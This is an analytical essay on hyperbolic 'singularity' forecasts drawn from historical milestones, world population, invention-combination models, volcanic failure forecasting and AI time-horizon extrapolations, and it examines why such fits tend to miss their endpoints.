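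S-curves can also be nested, with several small ones following each other inside a large one. LePoire's model of history, which has three phases so far, is an example. In Modis's version, the small curves last longer and longer until the middle of the large one, then get shorter as it approaches its ceiling. A warehouse worker who noticed that computer models were changing three times as often as before could infer that the technology was about 87 per cent exhausted.

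Shrinking gaps would then be a sign of approaching limits. Modis's nest can't explain the whole list, because its shortest steps are about a sixth as long as its longest, whereas the milestone gaps shrink more than a hundred-million-fold. But from the 314-year gap after the Renaissance to the 45-year gap before the internet, the reduction is only about sevenfold, so a single nest could account for most of the acceleration over the period that fixes the endpoint.

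Korotayev also expects a slowdown, beginning around 2029. Bellina and colleagues object that limited resources and other constraints would cause the slowdown, but the equations behind the hyperbola include no such limits. The date at which the solution becomes infinite therefore does not indicate when growth will begin to slow.

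## What process could make the gaps shrink this way?

The milestone fits have no known mechanism behind them, which is the root of the objection that Bellina and colleagues raise about limits. After watching a kettle cool for ten minutes, we can predict its temperature in the eleventh because we know how kettles lose heat. We also know what would make the prediction fail, such as someone switching the kettle on. If we knew what process produced the past milestones, we could check whether it is still running and what would end it. Without a known mechanism, there is no more reason to extrapolate the hyperbola than any other curve that passes near the last few points.

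### Feedback on the rate

The slope of y = C/(t\* − t) is C/(t\* − t)², which equals y²/C. The fitted curve therefore obeys

dy/dt = y²/C

and any process that obeys this equation follows a hyperbola. In Korotayev's words, a twofold increase in the rate of milestones goes with a fourfold increase in the speed at which that rate rises. With C = 2, the rate doubles in the time it would take one milestone to arrive at the current rate. That means a century when milestones come once a century, and a decade when they come once a decade.

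This equation is the fitted curve in another form, so it adds no evidence for a law, but it shows what a cause would have to do. Dividing by y, the number of milestones per year, gives how much the rate changes with each milestone instead of each year. The result is y/C, so every milestone raises the rate by the same percentage. If every milestone raised it by the same amount, say one extra milestone per thousand years, the rate would grow exponentially and there would be no endpoint.

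It is a strong assumption that every gap shrinks by the same percentage. The gaps on Modis's list shrink by an average factor of 2.1, so cells with a nucleus, stone tools and the steam engine would each have had to roughly double the pace of what came next.

In ordinary population growth, more ancestors leave more descendants, and the total grows exponentially. *Mathematical Modeling of Biological and Social Phases of Big History* calls this first-order feedback and attributes hyperbolic growth to second-order feedback, in which a larger total also raises the growth per head. It reports that a hyperbola fits the diversity of life over roughly the last 540 million years much better than an exponential or an S-curve.

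### More people, more inventors

The process usually proposed for human history is a feedback loop between population and technology. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer argued that a larger population speeds up technological change because it contains more potential inventors. An invention also costs the same to make however many people use it, so a larger population benefits more from each one.

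Suppose every million people come up with ideas that raise food output by a small fixed percentage each year. Twice as many people then raise it by twice the percentage. If families grow until food per person is back where it was, the population grows by that percentage too. Its percentage growth is proportional to its size, so the number of people added each year is proportional to the square of its size:

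dP/dt = P²/K

where P is the population and K is a constant. This has the same form as the equation for the milestone rate, and its solution is P = K/(t\* − t).

Korotayev reports calculations by Alexey Fomin, who links this curve to the milestones by assuming that one arrives each time the population multiplies by some factor α. On the hyperbola, the time remaining falls by the same factor between milestones, so the gaps also shrink by a factor of α. For example, if the population in millions is 16/(16 − t), it reaches 1, 2, 4 and 8 million in years 0, 8, 12 and 14, which are the first four dates of the five-milestone example.

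In symbols, P = k · α^N, where N is the number of milestones so far and k is a constant. N therefore rises with the logarithm of the population, and the event rate is

dN/dt = (1/ln α)/(t\* − t)

This is the power law with exponent 1 and C = 1/ln α. Panov's factor of 2.67 gives C = 1.02, just over half of Korotayev's 1.886. Much of the difference comes from how Korotayev assigns rates to gaps.

Fomin finds that the population grew by a factor of about 2.8 from one milestone to the next in the human part of Panov's list. He puts both this factor and the factor by which the gaps shrink at between 2.5 and 2.8. Korotayev takes the match as a sign of "a fairly deep pattern" in global evolution.

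The match is weaker evidence than it seems. If the population follows a hyperbola that ends in 2027, the factor by which it grows between any two dates equals the ratio of the times remaining, whatever happened on those dates. Solar eclipses would match just as well if they were picked so that the time remaining fell by a factor of 2.67 from each to the next. Fomin's result therefore follows from the population and milestone hyperbolas having nearly the same endpoint, and it can't show that population growth produces milestones.

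The loop works only as long as extra output leads to extra people, and people can't multiply as fast as the formula eventually requires. On the hyperbola, the annual growth rate is one divided by the number of years remaining, so it is 2 per cent with 50 years left, 10 per cent with ten years left and 100 per cent with one. Children take well over a decade to become parents, so no human population could follow the curve to its end, even with unlimited food. The world's population has been falling behind the curve since the early 1970s.

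Panov's list ends in 1991, when about 5.4 billion people were alive. Fomin's rule implies that the next milestone would come only when the population reached about 14 billion. If milestones depend on the level of technology instead, a constant population could still produce them, but the gaps would stop shrinking because the number of inventors would no longer grow.

### Combining earlier inventions

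Another family of models starts from the economist Brian Arthur's idea that new inventions are combinations of old ones. *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016) starts with combinations of two inventions. Ten inventions form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling the number of inventions roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If a fixed share of the pairs leads to a new invention each year, the number of inventions follows a hyperbola.

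This can't be the process behind the milestone lists, because the number of milestones rises only with a logarithm. Bellina and colleagues get a logarithm by counting combinations of every size. They give a combination of i elements a weight of s^i, where s is between 0 and 1, so larger combinations are less likely to succeed. When a new element arrives, all the old combinations are still available, and each can also include the newcomer at s times its old weight. The total weight therefore grows by a factor of about 1 + s, which gives

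dM/dt = ν · (1 + s)^M = ν · e^(bM)

where M is the number of milestones, ν sets the timescale and b = ln(1 + s). Bellina and colleagues write β for b, but it is not the exponent of the power law. The rate y = dM/dt then obeys dy/dt = b · y², which is the feedback equation with C = 1/b. Their fit to the Modis–Kurzweil series gives b = 0.513 and s = 0.67, so C is 1.95.

The model produces an exponent of exactly 1, but the fitted s doesn't reproduce the list. If s is 0.67, each milestone multiplies the rate by about 1.67, for a total increase of less than a millionfold over the whole series. The rate on the list rises more than a hundred-millionfold. The two differ because Bellina and colleagues fitted the rate against the date, not against the number of milestones, and these methods give different results when gaps are this long. A higher s would help, but even at the limit of 1, each milestone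 only about doubles the number of combinations, while the gaps on Panov's list shrink by an average factor of 2.7.

It is also hard to say what is being combined. The elements are the milestones themselves, so the steam engine would be a combination of earlier milestones such as the Cambrian explosion, the first flowering plants and the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Bellina and colleagues say they allow every combination because they know of no specific mechanism behind the milestones.

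The modellers count different combinations for other data. For world population they count only pairs, because reproduction takes two people. But births depend on the number of actual couples, which is proportional to the population, while the model counts all the couples that could form, which is proportional to the population squared. For US patents, the elements are the patent office's technology codes. The number of codes grew roughly linearly up to 1980, so the model gives exponential growth in patents and no singularity. Since the modellers can choose which combinations to count, a good fit is little evidence that combination is the cause.

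Solé, Amor and Valverde fitted patents differently in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (2014), a preprint of the 2016 paper. They found that the total number of patents after 1980 followed a hyperbola with an endpoint in 2027, while two earlier stretches of the same record followed laws with no endpoint. They warn in a footnote that deciding which part to fit is "far from simple". The published version leaves out the fit and says the model isn't meant to reproduce the patent data.

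### Does a step-by-step model have a singularity?

Real inventions come one at a time, and Bellina and colleagues argue that a model that includes this constraint has no finite-time singularity. Whether they are right depends on the kind of step.

They are right if each step is a fixed length of time. In the version of their model where every combination succeeds, updated once a year, one element becomes 2 after a year, 5 after two years, 36 after three and about 69 billion after four. The next number has about 21 billion digits, but it and all later ones are finite because nobody can build on an invention until the following year. If a delay like this exists in reality, it removes the singularity. If the yearly step is only a convenience of calculation, a shorter step would make the explosion come sooner.

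Their milestone forecast instead goes from one event to the next, so each gap is shorter than the one before by a constant factor of 1 + b, or 1.513. The last gap on the list is 45 years and ends in 2015 by their dating, so the next is 45/1.513, or 29.7 years. They give the next two milestones as 2045 and 2065, and the calculation continues in the table.

| Milestones after 2015 | Gap before it | Date |
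|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7 years | 2045 |
| 2 | 19.7 years | 2064 |
| 3 | 13.0 years | 2077 |
| 4 | 8.6 years | 2086 |
| 5 | 5.7 years | 2092 |
| 10 | 0.7 years | 2101 |
| 20 | 4 days | 2103 |

The remaining gaps have a finite sum:

29.7 · (1 + 1/1.513 + 1/1.513² + …) = 45/0.513 = 87.7 years

so the dates converge near 2103. The discrete model therefore has a singularity too, about 45 years after the one in 2058 that the continuous model gives. With the internet in 1995, where Modis puts it, the next milestone would have come in about 2025 and the endpoint would be near 2083.

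### When old inventions stop being useful

The combination models described so far assume that an invention never becomes obsolete. Solé and colleagues drop this assumption. They measure an invention's age by the number of inventions made after it, and compare two ways its usefulness could fade.

In the first, an invention's usefulness is proportional to age^(−γ). With γ = 1/2, an invention a hundred times as old is a tenth as likely to be used again. If each new invention combines k old ones and γ is below 1, the number of inventions, N, grows at a rate proportional to N^(k(1−γ)). A singularity requires an exponent above 1, so k must be greater than 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 1/2, combining pairs gives exponential growth, and a singularity requires combinations of three or more. With γ = 0.8, it requires combinations of six or more.

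In the second, each new invention makes all the older ones less useful by a fixed percentage. The stock of useful inventions therefore levels off, and so does the number of useful pairs. New inventions eventually arrive at a constant rate, so there is no singularity. Solé and colleagues call the growing mass of forgotten inventions a "black hole".

Growth in this second case looks hyperbolic for a long time. In the numerical example, which starts with 5,000 inventions, early growth follows a hyperbola that becomes infinite at its endpoint in year 250. The full equation gives about 30,000 inventions in year 213, compared with 34,000 on the hyperbola, and about 144,000 in year 250. Within a few more decades, growth settles at 200,000 a year. Someone who fitted a hyperbola in year 213 could have been right that inventions come from combining pairs and still have been wrong about the endpoint.

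Likewise, if only the latest ten milestones in the milestone model could still combine, the number of possible combinations would stop growing and the gaps would settle at a constant length. The endpoint therefore depends on old milestones, such as multicellular life, staying as available for new combinations as recent ones, such as the transistor.

Solé and colleagues mention another limit, people's ability to turn a large number of possible ideas into something usable. Their models also leave out the resources needed to develop inventions. Either limit could slow growth even if no invention ever became obsolete.

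### Machines that improve machines

The loop between population and invention is slow because it takes decades to raise an inventor. Machines that do research would remove that delay. In *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, a revision of a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky (2001) asks what happens if computing speeds double every two years and computer-based AIs do the research. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes the passage, which gives the doubling time first as two years, then as "two years of work", and then as two subjective years, meaning years as the researchers experience them.

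If the researchers run on the computers they improve, each doubling still takes them two subjective years but only half as much calendar time as the one before. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one and the third takes six months. The gaps keep halving, as in the five-milestone example, and the whole series adds up to four years, so infinitely many doublings happen within four years of the start. By the eleventh doubling, two years of research have to fit into 17 hours, and by the twenty-first into one minute.

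Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had already treated machines as potential researchers. In Kendiukhov's summary of the model, the effective size of the computer science community, including both people and machines, depends on AI spending and computing power per dollar. This is a feedback loop only if a larger community also makes the price of computing power fall faster. Solomonoff expected a general theory of problem solving sometime between 1986 and 2035, and self-improving machines five to ten years after that. A self-improvement model can give the time from the start of the loop to its endpoint, but the start date has to be estimated separately.

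Kendiukhov illustrates this with processor performance, which he takes to double every 18 months. If machines begin a hundred times below human level, they catch up in about ten years. They then take over their own design, and growth becomes hyperbolic, with an endpoint 2.16 years later, or about 2032 if the count starts in 2020, when he wrote. He stresses that the numbers are only an illustration.

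The time left is 2.16 years if the speed of improvement is proportional to A², where A is the AI's level. If the speed is instead proportional to A^n, and growth at the moment of takeover is the same, the time left is 2.16/(n − 1) years.

| Power n | Years from takeover to the endpoint |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 |
| 1.5 | 4.3 |
| 1.1 | 22 |
| 1.01 | 216 |
| 1 | no endpoint |

Yudkowsky's later essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* suggests how weak the feedback can be when people are still the designers. Moore's Law describes the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Yudkowsky guesses that if Intel's engineers had computers from ten years in the future, the doubling time would fall only from 18 months to about 17, because computing power isn't what holds the engineers back. Those computers would be about a hundred times faster, so his guess corresponds to an n of about 1.012 and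 an endpoint some 175 years away.

If the machines do the engineering, faster hardware speeds up all of their thinking, but not necessarily the rest of the work. Suppose that making and testing a new generation of chips takes a month however fast the designers think. The doublings then take 25 months, 13, 7, 4, 2.5 and so on, and never less than one. Infinitely many of them would take forever, so this fixed month is enough to remove the singularity. Speed would still end up doubling about once a month.

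The singularity also disappears if research ability grows too slowly with computing power. According to Princeton CITP, the blog of the university's technology policy centre, computers' chess ratings rose in a straight line for more than 30 years while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. If research ability also grew with the logarithm of computing power, improvement would follow the A · ln(A) law, which has no endpoint.

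But chess ratings are a poor guide to this because the scale is logarithmic. A player rated 100 points higher is expected to win 64 per cent of the time, so every 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8. The programs' odds of winning did grow exponentially. For self-improvement, the relevant measure is how much sooner a better program finishes the next design, which chess ratings don't measure.

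### From galaxies to telegraphs

None of these mechanisms applies to every gap in a list. The first gap in the Modis–Kurzweil series runs from the Milky Way to the origin of life on Earth. Its length depended largely on when the Sun and its planets formed, and nothing on Earth was reproducing or inventing yet. Panov's list avoids this problem by starting with the origin of life, but most of its time span comes before there were any inventors, and neither list includes self-improving machines.

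Korotayev expected a single curve because he and his colleagues had already found hyperbolic growth in both biological and social evolution. But two processes can each grow hyperbolically without sharing an endpoint. Under the feedback equation, the time left until the endpoint is C/y, so it depends on the current rate and the strength of the feedback. Both could have changed when inventors replaced genes as the main source of milestones.

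The charts couldn't reveal such a change. Suppose a biological process produced all the milestones up to the first stone tools, 2.2 million years ago, and was heading for an endpoint 100,000 years from now. Measuring from that endpoint instead of 2029 changes the time remaining by less than 5 per cent at the stone tools, and by even less at earlier milestones. That is much smaller than the roughly 20 per cent by which the typical gap misses the fitted line. A straight line on the chart is therefore compatible with a series of unrelated processes with endpoints many thousands of years apart.

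Malkov's *About the Singularity in Biological and Social Evolution* offers an explanation that covers both biology and society, though not galaxies. It attributes hyperbolic trends to the transitions that follow periodic revolutions, as each revolution opens new ecological niches. If this is right, each hyperbola would end once the new niches were full, possibly long before it reached its singularity.

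If the recent acceleration comes from a human process such as Kremer's loop, only the milestones that this process produced can support a forecast. Milestones from the billions of years before it extend the line, but they are not evidence that the loop will keep running until 2029.

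## What happened when such fits reached their dates?

The feedback between population and invention has already produced one forecast whose date has passed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted world population with a hyperbola that becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. About 8.3 billion people are alive, according to the UN estimate in Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026). Statistical offices count people, so checking the forecast doesn't require deciding which milestones count as major. This is only one case, but it is better documented than any milestone forecast.

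### The 1960 forecast

In most animals, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for food. Von Foerster and colleagues, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, argued that people might be different. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population could provide for itself better and grow faster per head. They made growth per head proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the population and k is a number to find from the data. The solution is

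N = K/(t\* − t)^k

where K is a constant. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and excluded any that seemed to repeat another. A least-squares fit gave

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

with an error of 5.5 years either way on the endpoint. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7 per cent. The decimal .87 falls in the middle of November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, calls the choice of day a joke.

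Von Foerster and colleagues thought they could predict the endpoint to within about ten years, because they were extrapolating only 4 per cent beyond their last observation (69 years, against the 1,958 already covered). Measured in doublings, however, the extrapolation was longer than the record. On their curve, population doubled about five times between the year 1 and 1958, and had to double six more times by one year before the endpoint.

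The curve also fails when extended far into the past. It implies that the world had a single inhabitant about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

### When did population leave the curve?

The table compares the 1960 curve with UN estimates for the middle of each year.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth over the previous decade, curve | Growth over the previous decade, actual |
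|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | – | – |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 18% | 23% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 21% | 20% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 27% | 20% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 37% | 16% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 60% | 14% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 155% | 12% |

For three decades, von Foerster's population forecast was, if anything, too low. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), says it was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s.

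The acceleration had already stopped by then. On a hyperbola, percentage growth must keep rising, but the population grew by 23 per cent in the 1960s and 20 per cent in the 1970s, and growth never returned to its 1960s level. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, also cited by UA.News, puts the peak growth rate in the early 1960s, within a few years of the paper's publication. Population stayed above the curve for another three decades because it had started above it.

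This explains why published dates for the departure differ so much. Korotayev puts it in the early 1970s, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts it in the late 1970s. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) gives about 1993, while according to a talk abstract from the Canadian Mathematical Society (2010), population was still ahead of schedule in 1994. The last two sources compare actual population with the 1960 curve, which it fell below at about that time. Korotayev uses a constant of 215 billion instead of 179 billion, which puts the curve close to the actual population in 1970, so the shortfall appears soon afterwards.

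In 1990 the population was still within 5 per cent of the prediction, some twenty years after growth had stopped accelerating. Agreement with a hyperbola several decades before its endpoint is therefore weak evidence that the process behind it is still operating.

Von Foerster and colleagues had also proposed a way to prevent the singularity, a control mechanism called a "peoplo-stat" that would cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level and the average family to just over two children. No world authority set one up, but the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK.

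### A second hyperbola, ending in 2030

Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, repeated the analysis with data up to 2023. He plotted one divided by the population. If growth is hyperbolic, this value falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the endpoint. The line that starts in 1700 reaches zero in 2030.

Before 1700, population followed a slower curve with an endpoint in 3130. Around 1693 the line became about four times as steep, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. A fit to these data in 1690 would have put the endpoint eleven centuries too late. Von Foerster and colleagues fitted a single curve across both periods, and their remark that Charlemagne could have come within 300 years of the date depends on the population estimates they had in 1960. A milestone chart could easily hide a similar switch from one endpoint to another.

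Since the population can't become infinite, Yakovenko replaces the last part of the hyperbola with a smooth peak. In simplified form, his formula is

1/N = √((2030 − t)² + 32²)/C

where C is 263 billion. When 2030 is centuries away, the 32 hardly matters and the formula is a hyperbola. In 2030 only the 32 is left, so population peaks at 263/32, or about 8.2 billion, and then falls as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062. The peak is about 64 years wide, roughly a human lifetime. Yakovenko expects the hyperbola to fail at about this scale, because the growth of a population can't keep speeding up within the lifetime of its members.

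The UN's current population estimate is already above the fitted maximum of 8.23 billion, four years before the forecast peak. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower, and says that the fit doesn't necessarily apply to UN data. But the UN also expects decades of further growth, to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to its 2024 projection in Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024). The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion in 2056, according to АПН's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* (2026).

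World population had also fallen below the hyperbola by 2000, though Yakovenko says the divergence came after that year. With his parameters, the unmodified hyperbola gives about 8.5 billion people in 2000, when only 6.2 billion were alive.

Other formulas smooth the same hyperbola differently. In the formula of Kapitza, whose shrinking periods of history Panov adopted, the annual population increase peaks at the endpoint, and the total levels off without falling. Yakovenko objects that the annual increase had already peaked by 2000, whereas the straight line leads to 2030. The endpoint can also change if the exponent is allowed to vary. Physics of Risk's *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonable fit with an endpoint of 2100 and an exponent of 1.17.

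### Milestones that were due

Panov's fit to his list of milestones put the singularity at 2004, give or take 15 years, and that whole range has passed. Korotayev reports that Panov soon turned to studying the slowdown of scientific and technological growth.

Modis fitted an exponential against milestone number, which predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. He later checked these forecasts and says none of the milestones arrived, because the many smaller advances since the 1990s include "nothing like the Internet, DNA, or nuclear energy". He had already found the first three missing in an earlier check, which used 2008 instead of 2009 as the first date. The bell curve he prefers puts the next milestone around 2033, which he suggested might be a cluster of achievements in artificial intelligence, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

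He has since revised his list of milestones, so his verdict that nothing had happened no longer holds. The newer list has 14 milestones, including AI, dated 2023. That is 28 years after the internet, whereas the exponential predicted a gap of 14 years and the bell curve 38. The exponential was therefore off by 14 years and the bell curve by ten.

Korotayev's fit to the older Modis–Kurzweil series, with its endpoint in 2029, also implies forecasts, although he doesn't treat them as such. After the internet in 1995, the fit predicts gaps of 16.7, 8.5, 4.3 and 2.2 years, so milestones should have arrived around 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Two more would follow by the middle of 2028, and then the gaps would shrink to months and weeks. It is easy to name an event for each of the first four dates, but no harder to argue that it isn't a milestone.

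| Date due | Candidate | Reason to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | CRISPR gene editing | The list already includes the structure of DNA and the human genome |
| 2020 | The Covid-19 pandemic and mRNA vaccines | The list leaves out the Black Death and the first vaccine |
| 2024 | First calendar year more than 1.5 °C warmer than pre-industrial times | Warming is gradual, and 1.5 is a round number |
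| 2026 | World fertility probably falls below replacement level | Fertility has been falling since the 1960s |

The candidate for 2026 comes from Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, who say that no war or pandemic had ever pushed world fertility so low. The candidate for 2024 resembles the devastation of species and the environment by human activities, which Paul Boyer, one of Modis's sources, had listed as a future milestone without a date.

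Events could also easily match the forecasts by coincidence. A typical gap on Modis's list deviates from the formula by about 20 per cent. If the new gaps are allowed the same deviation, the four forecasts cover about two-thirds of the time since 2008, so an important event from that period, chosen without regard to its date, would match one of them about two times in three.

Missing milestones don't refute the hyperbola either, because a new fit can give a later endpoint. With the exponent fixed at 1, the Modis–Kurzweil series gives an endpoint of 2027, and adding AI in 2023 as the next milestone moves it to about 2043. A supporter could also say that milestones take time to recognise, and that historians may one day pick out events from 2012 and 2020 that seem minor now. If so, nobody can score these forecasts until long after their dates.

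A fair test would need a rule, fixed in advance, for which events count as milestones. For example, the forecaster could name a set of encyclopaedias and say how many must include an event in their future editions for it to count. None of the milestone forecasts came with such a rule.

### Henry Adams and the year 1921

The American historian Henry Adams made a similar forecast in 1909, in the essay *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*. He divided the history of thought into phases and assumed that each phase's length in years was the square root of the previous one's. He put the mechanical phase at 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so the electric phase would last about 17 years, until 1917. An "ethereal" phase of about four years would then bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. Adams allowed that the mechanical phase might last a hundred years longer, which would move the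 limit to about 2025.

Both dates have passed without any obvious limit to thought. A more basic problem with the rule is that the square root of a duration depends on the unit used to measure it. The mechanical phase lasted 3,600 months, so the electric phase would last 60 months and end in 1905 instead of 1917. Someone looking for confirmation could find it in either year, since Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and the Russian Revolution came in 1917.

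The rule doesn't lead to an endpoint either, because repeated square roots of a number above 1 approach 1. After the four-year phase, the next ones would last about 2.0, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1 years. No later phase would be shorter than a year, so infinitely many phases would take forever. Adams got a final date only because he stopped after the ethereal phase.

Panov's constant shrink factor avoids both problems. Adams also had only one phase with both a start and an end date, so he could not check the rule before applying it to the future.

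### Volcanoes and earthquakes

Geologists fit the same curve to events whose endpoint they can observe. Before some eruptions, the ground moves faster and faster and small earthquakes become more frequent. In *A method for prediction of volcanic eruptions* (1988), the geologist Barry Voight described this with an equation in which the rate grows at a speed proportional to a power of itself. The power is often close to 2, which gives the feedback equation behind the milestone hyperbola. One divided by the rate then falls in a straight line, and the forecast date of the eruption is where the line reaches zero. Geologists call this the failure forecast method. Yakovenko's population plot uses the same method, as does the straight line that Bellina and colleagues drew through the milestone gaps, since a gap is one divided by a rate.

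The acceleration before a volcanic eruption has a known physical cause. Each crack in the rock puts more stress on the rock around it, which causes more cracks until the rock gives way. Forecasters can also keep measuring until the eruption and compare many cases, but neither is possible with the history of civilisation.

Even so, the method performs worse than the published examples suggest. In *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena* (2011), Bell and colleagues point out that researchers had mostly applied it to events that had already happened and had never formally evaluated it. They tested it on simulated data, laboratory experiments and volcano records, and found its forecasts biased and imprecise.

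The bias comes from fitting a straight line to one divided by a count. Suppose a volcano averages four small earthquakes a day. A day with two and a day with six are equally far from that average, but dividing one by each count gives 0.5 for the quiet day and 0.17 for the busy one, compared with 0.25 for an average day. The quiet day is now three times as far from the line as the busy one, so a least-squares fit gives it much more weight. Bell and colleagues got better forecasts from a model that treats the data as random counts.

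Korotayev's fit uses logarithms, which reduces this bias. It still depends on very few recent events, whereas a restless volcano can produce hundreds of earthquakes. Forecasts made after the event have another weakness, which matters for both volcanoes and milestones. A researcher who starts from known eruptions will find the accelerations before them but miss those that died away harmlessly, so the successes don't show how often such forecasts are right.

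Earthquake research gives a clearer warning about such fits. Some seismologists thought that small and medium earthquakes release energy at an accelerating rate before a large one, following a power law that ends at the large earthquake's date. To find the pattern, they usually chose the area and period around each large earthquake that gave the strongest acceleration.

Hardebeck, Felzer and Michael (2008) tested the idea in *Improved tests reveal that the accelerating moment release hypothesis is statistically insignificant*. They used large earthquakes in California and Nevada between 1950 and 2006, and the Sumatra earthquake of 2004. By adjusting the area and period, they could find either acceleration or deceleration before these earthquakes. They then made artificial earthquake catalogues with ordinary clustering (foreshocks and aftershocks) but no built-in acceleration. When they searched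 these in the same way, they found signals similar to those in the real data.

Someone compiling milestones has the same kind of freedom. The seismologists could measure how much their choices mattered by generating thousands of earthquakes with a known pattern. Nobody can generate alternative histories of life and technology, so the nearest substitute is an invented list of dates.

### Acceleration, transition or slowdown

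Authors who accept the milestone hyperbola disagree about what its endpoint means. Taken literally, the fit with a 2029 endpoint implies that change will speed up by several orders of magnitude within a few years. Korotayev sees no reason to expect this, just as there was no reason to expect population growth to speed up that much by November 2026.

Nazaretyan interprets the endpoint as a major transition. Big historians, who study the past from the Big Bang to the present, divide it into thresholds. Agriculture is the seventh and the modern revolution is the eighth. According to Korotayev, Nazaretyan expects the ninth around the middle of this century and thinks it will be much more profound than those two. Nazaretyan bases the date on what he calls a nearly unanimous result of independent calculations. Korotayev replies that two of the authors Nazaretyan relies on, Kurzweil and the Australian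 economist Graeme Snooks, never calculated an endpoint, and that the third, Panov, got 2004. A transition would also be hard to recognise, because the curve doesn't show what kind of change to expect.

Korotayev, Modis and LePoire take the endpoint as a sign that change is about to slow down, or already has. Korotayev dates the turning point for world population to 1973, and argues that the slowdown in milestones also began a few decades before 2029. He quotes LePoire, who expects a slowdown because of more expensive energy, limited natural resources, fewer fundamental discoveries in physics and the cost of protecting the environment.

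Modis adds an argument from entropy, which he treats as a measure of disorder. Cream resting on coffee is easy to describe, and so is a fully mixed cup, but the swirls in between are complicated. In a closed system, disorder keeps increasing towards a maximum, so complexity should rise and then fall. He concludes that the complexity of the human world is now at its peak. However, the Earth isn't a closed system, because it receives energy from the Sun, and Modis himself describes the world of the milestones as an open system. He also gets the date of the peak from the bell curve he fitted to the list, not from the entropy argument.

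World population is the best evidence for the slowdown reading, since its growth slowed before the endpoint of 2027. The growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, the number of people added each year peaked around 1990, and the population itself will probably peak in the 2050s at the earliest. But the endpoint was a poor guide to the timing, since none of these dates is within 25 years of it.

Korotayev argues that the real implication of the 1960 paper was that a centuries-old pattern of growth was about to end. Any hyperbola fitted to something that can't become infinite has a similar implication. The pattern must fail by the endpoint, but it can fail much earlier, and for population it failed about half a century earlier. If the acceleration of milestones had ended equally early, it would have stopped in the 1970s. Modis's older list has gaps of 50 and then 45 years in the twentieth century,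 so it would look much the same whether or not that had happened.

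## Do measurements of AI progress show the same pattern?

Measuring an AI capability over time avoids having to judge which events belong on a list of milestones, such as whether to include CRISPR. Each doubling of the capability can count as one milestone, and that rule is fixed before the data arrive.

Forecasters have mostly applied this idea to the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives AI models software tasks and estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time.

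### Ten times the first doubling

Suppose the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The total time is

T · (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = T/(1 − 0.9) = 10T

so infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first. In the terms used for milestones, r is 1.11 and C is 10. Each gap takes up a tenth of the time remaining, compared with about half in Korotayev's fits.

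*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses this curve to estimate when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecast was part of the research behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The forecast starts from an 80% horizon (the length of task a model completes 80% of the time) of 15 minutes, the value for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the series adds up to 45 months, which puts the endpoint around the end of 2028.

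Lifland gave this curve a probability of 45 per cent and Jurkovic gave it 40. Both gave most of the rest to a constant doubling time. Their central estimates of the horizon a superhuman coder would need were further apart, at ten years of human work for Lifland and 1.5 months for Jurkovic.

| Horizon to reach | Doublings from 15 minutes | Time at a constant 4.5 months | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
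|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (250 working hours) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (20,000 working hours) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | infinite | never | 45 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's, but the shrinking curve reaches it only eight months later. These times exclude the full forecast's adjustments for the AI's cost and speed, its help with AI research, and the lead that companies' internal models may have over public ones.

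### The dispute over the curve

The best-known critic of this forecast, a computational physicist who writes as titotal, points out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that the endpoint depends only on the first doubling time and the percentage by which later ones shrink. The starting horizon makes no difference. A Reddit user ran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median was 2035.

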